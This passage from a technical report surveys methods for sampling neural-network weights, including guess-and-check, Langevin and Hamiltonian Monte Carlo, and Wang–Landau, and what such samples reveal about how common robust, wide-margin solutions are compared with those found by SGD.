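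Their comparison holds only between networks with similar training loss. Larger weights alone can lower the loss, so they first rescaled each layer's weights to a standard size. Most of the random solutions still had a higher loss than the trained ones, so without matching for loss, SGD would have done much better than random sampling.

Later work disputes the result. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) describes experiments by Peleg and Hein in which guess-and-check gave worse test accuracy than SGD. Peleg and Hein attributed the earlier result to the choice of initial weights and the method of normalising the loss.

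None of these experiments measured margins, but a fourth step could measure them for every network that passes the check. A mixed-integer verifier might give exact margins for networks this small. Chiang and colleagues ask in their slides whether volume could explain adversarial examples, and show one decision boundary with more than 10,000 times the volume of another. They suggest that networks may be non-robust because of their architecture. In this report's terms, however, that would not be a capacity failure, because the architecture can still represent the boundary with less volume.

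Guessing weights quickly becomes impractical as the number of images grows. If a random network labelled each image independently, with every class equally likely, fitting 32 images would take about 4 billion guesses with two classes and 10³² with ten. Real networks give similar images similar labels, which reduces the number of guesses, but requiring a margin increases it.

### Sampling with gradients

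Monte Carlo methods generate each new set of weights by taking a random step from the previous one. The steps are designed so that, in a long run, the time spent at weights w is proportional to e^(−U(w)/T), where U is usually the training loss plus a penalty on large weights, and T is called the temperature. At low temperatures the sampler spends most of its time at weights with low loss.

Langevin sampling adds noise to gradient descent. With η for the step size and ξ for fresh standard Gaussian noise, each step is

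w ← w − η∇U(w) + √(2ηT) ξ

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, also called hybrid Monte Carlo, takes longer steps by treating the weights as the position of a moving particle:

1. Give every weight a random momentum, drawn from a Gaussian whose variance is T.
2. Simulate the motion in many small steps. The momentum moves the weights, and the gradient of U changes the momentum.
3. Add U to half the sum of the squared momenta to get the total energy before and after the motion. If the total rose by ΔH, accept the new weights with probability e^(−ΔH/T). If it fell, always accept them.

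Exact motion would conserve the total energy, so the third step corrects only for errors in the simulation. The sampler can therefore move far and still accept most moves.

A sampler can estimate a tiny share of robust solutions by raising the required margin in stages. At each stage, it draws solutions that meet the current margin and records the fraction that also meet the next one. Multiplying these fractions gives an estimate of the share. Fifty stages that each keep 10% of the samples would be enough to measure a share of 10⁻⁵⁰, if the sampler explores every stage properly.

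### Typical and wide-margin solutions of a small network

*Sampling the space of solutions of an artificial neural network* (Zambon, Malatesta and colleagues, 2025) applies Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to a network with 1,000 inputs and 50 hidden ReLU units. Each hidden unit receives its own 20 inputs, and only the 1,000 weights into these units can change. The patterns and labels are random.

Earlier theoretical work puts the limit for this type of network at about 2.65 patterns per weight. Gradient descent on all the patterns at once stopped reaching zero training error at about 1.8 patterns per weight, so with 2,200 patterns there should be solutions that it does not find. The problem is the optimisation rather than the objective, because scaling up any solution brings its cross-entropy close to zero, apart from a small penalty on large weights.

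Sampling was also difficult near this limit. At 1.8 patterns per weight and low temperature, the sampler kept zero training error but stayed close to its starting weights. The cosine similarity was near 1 between weights from the same run, but about 0.63 between weights from different runs. A sampler that had explored all the solutions would give the same similarity within and between runs. At higher temperatures the two similarities agreed, but the network no longer fitted all the patterns. At 0.2 patterns per weight, the sampler moved freely at every temperature tested.

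Zambon and colleagues then compared typical solutions with solutions required to have a margin κ, using a calculation for very large networks with 0.1 patterns per weight. This margin is in the output score, but for a ReLU network it also guarantees an input margin of at least κ, because at the weight size in this calculation, moving the input by a distance of 1 changes the score by at most 1.

They followed the shortest path between two solutions while keeping the size of the weights constant:

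- Between two typical solutions, training errors appear as soon as the path leaves either end.
- Between two solutions with a moderate margin, the path stays free of errors near both ends.
- Above a certain margin, the whole path is free of errors.
- With a still larger margin, a solution has an error-free path to every typical solution.

Typical solutions are therefore at the edge of the region of weights that fit the data, and the most robust ones are at its centre. The calculation does not give the share of solutions with each margin.

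It does show that the choice of loss affects which solutions a sampler finds. In this regime, low-temperature sampling with cross-entropy produces solutions deep inside the wide-margin region. Someone who took these for typical solutions would greatly overestimate how common robust solutions are.

### What a sample can prove

One robust network is enough to prove sufficient capacity. If none of 1,000 independent samples is robust, the share of robust solutions is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, but it need not be zero. This limit requires independent samples, because ten thousand draws from a sampler trapped near its starting point may provide little more information than one.

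The share also depends on how the weights determine the network's function. Consider a classifier on a line that must separate a point at 0 from a point at 1 with a threshold b. If b is uniform between 0 and 1, half of the solutions have a margin of at least 0.25. If instead b = c¹⁰, where the weight c is uniform between 0 and 1, the possible thresholds are the same but only about 10% of solutions have that margin.

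A share therefore means little unless the distribution of the weights is stated. The distribution of starting weights used in training is a natural choice for comparing sampling with training, but another distribution could give a very different share.

### Larger networks

Pakman and colleagues estimated the volume of solutions for networks with about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each +1 or −1. They used 30, 300 or 600 training images from all ten classes of MNIST or Fashion-MNIST. Their method, the Wang–Landau algorithm, keeps a running estimate g of how many weight settings give each combination of training and test accuracy:

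1. Flip a few randomly chosen weights, usually between three and nine.
2. Measure the training and test accuracy of the new network.
3. Accept the change with probability g(old)/g(new), or always if this ratio exceeds 1.
4. Multiply g for the current accuracies by a factor above 1, which makes a return to them less likely. Reduce this factor as the visits even out.

The algorithm searches for rare combinations that guessing would never reach. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) had used it similarly. Pakman and colleagues found that SGD's advantage over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew, which may explain why earlier studies disagreed. Replacing test accuracy with the smallest training margin would make this a test of robustness, but every step would then require running an attack or a verifier on all the training images.

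For continuous weights, Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, studied a ReLU network drawn uniformly from those that fit the data, though they say such sampling is infeasible in practice. They proved that this network does well on new data if a much smaller network can represent the true function, because the large network can copy the small one in many ways and these copies fill a large volume of weight space. The result holds even when the network has to fit some wrong training labels. But it concerns ordinary error, not robustness, and Sanyal and colleagues proved that fitting wrong labels can leave a classifier open to attack almost everywhere.

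The largest experiments sample only near trained weights. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added Gaussian noise to the weights of Qwen2.5 language models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. The share of random changes that improved performance on a given task rose steadily with model size. Choosing the best of many randomly changed models and combining their answers by majority vote was competitive with standard methods of further training. Without the initial training, good solutions near the starting weights were extremely rare.

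The same approach could measure what fraction of the weight settings near those of a robust image classifier are also robust. It would not measure how common robust settings are among all those the architecture allows. A large region of low loss is also not enough to establish robustness. *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* proves that a flat loss around the trained weights implies local but not global robustness to adversarial perturbations.
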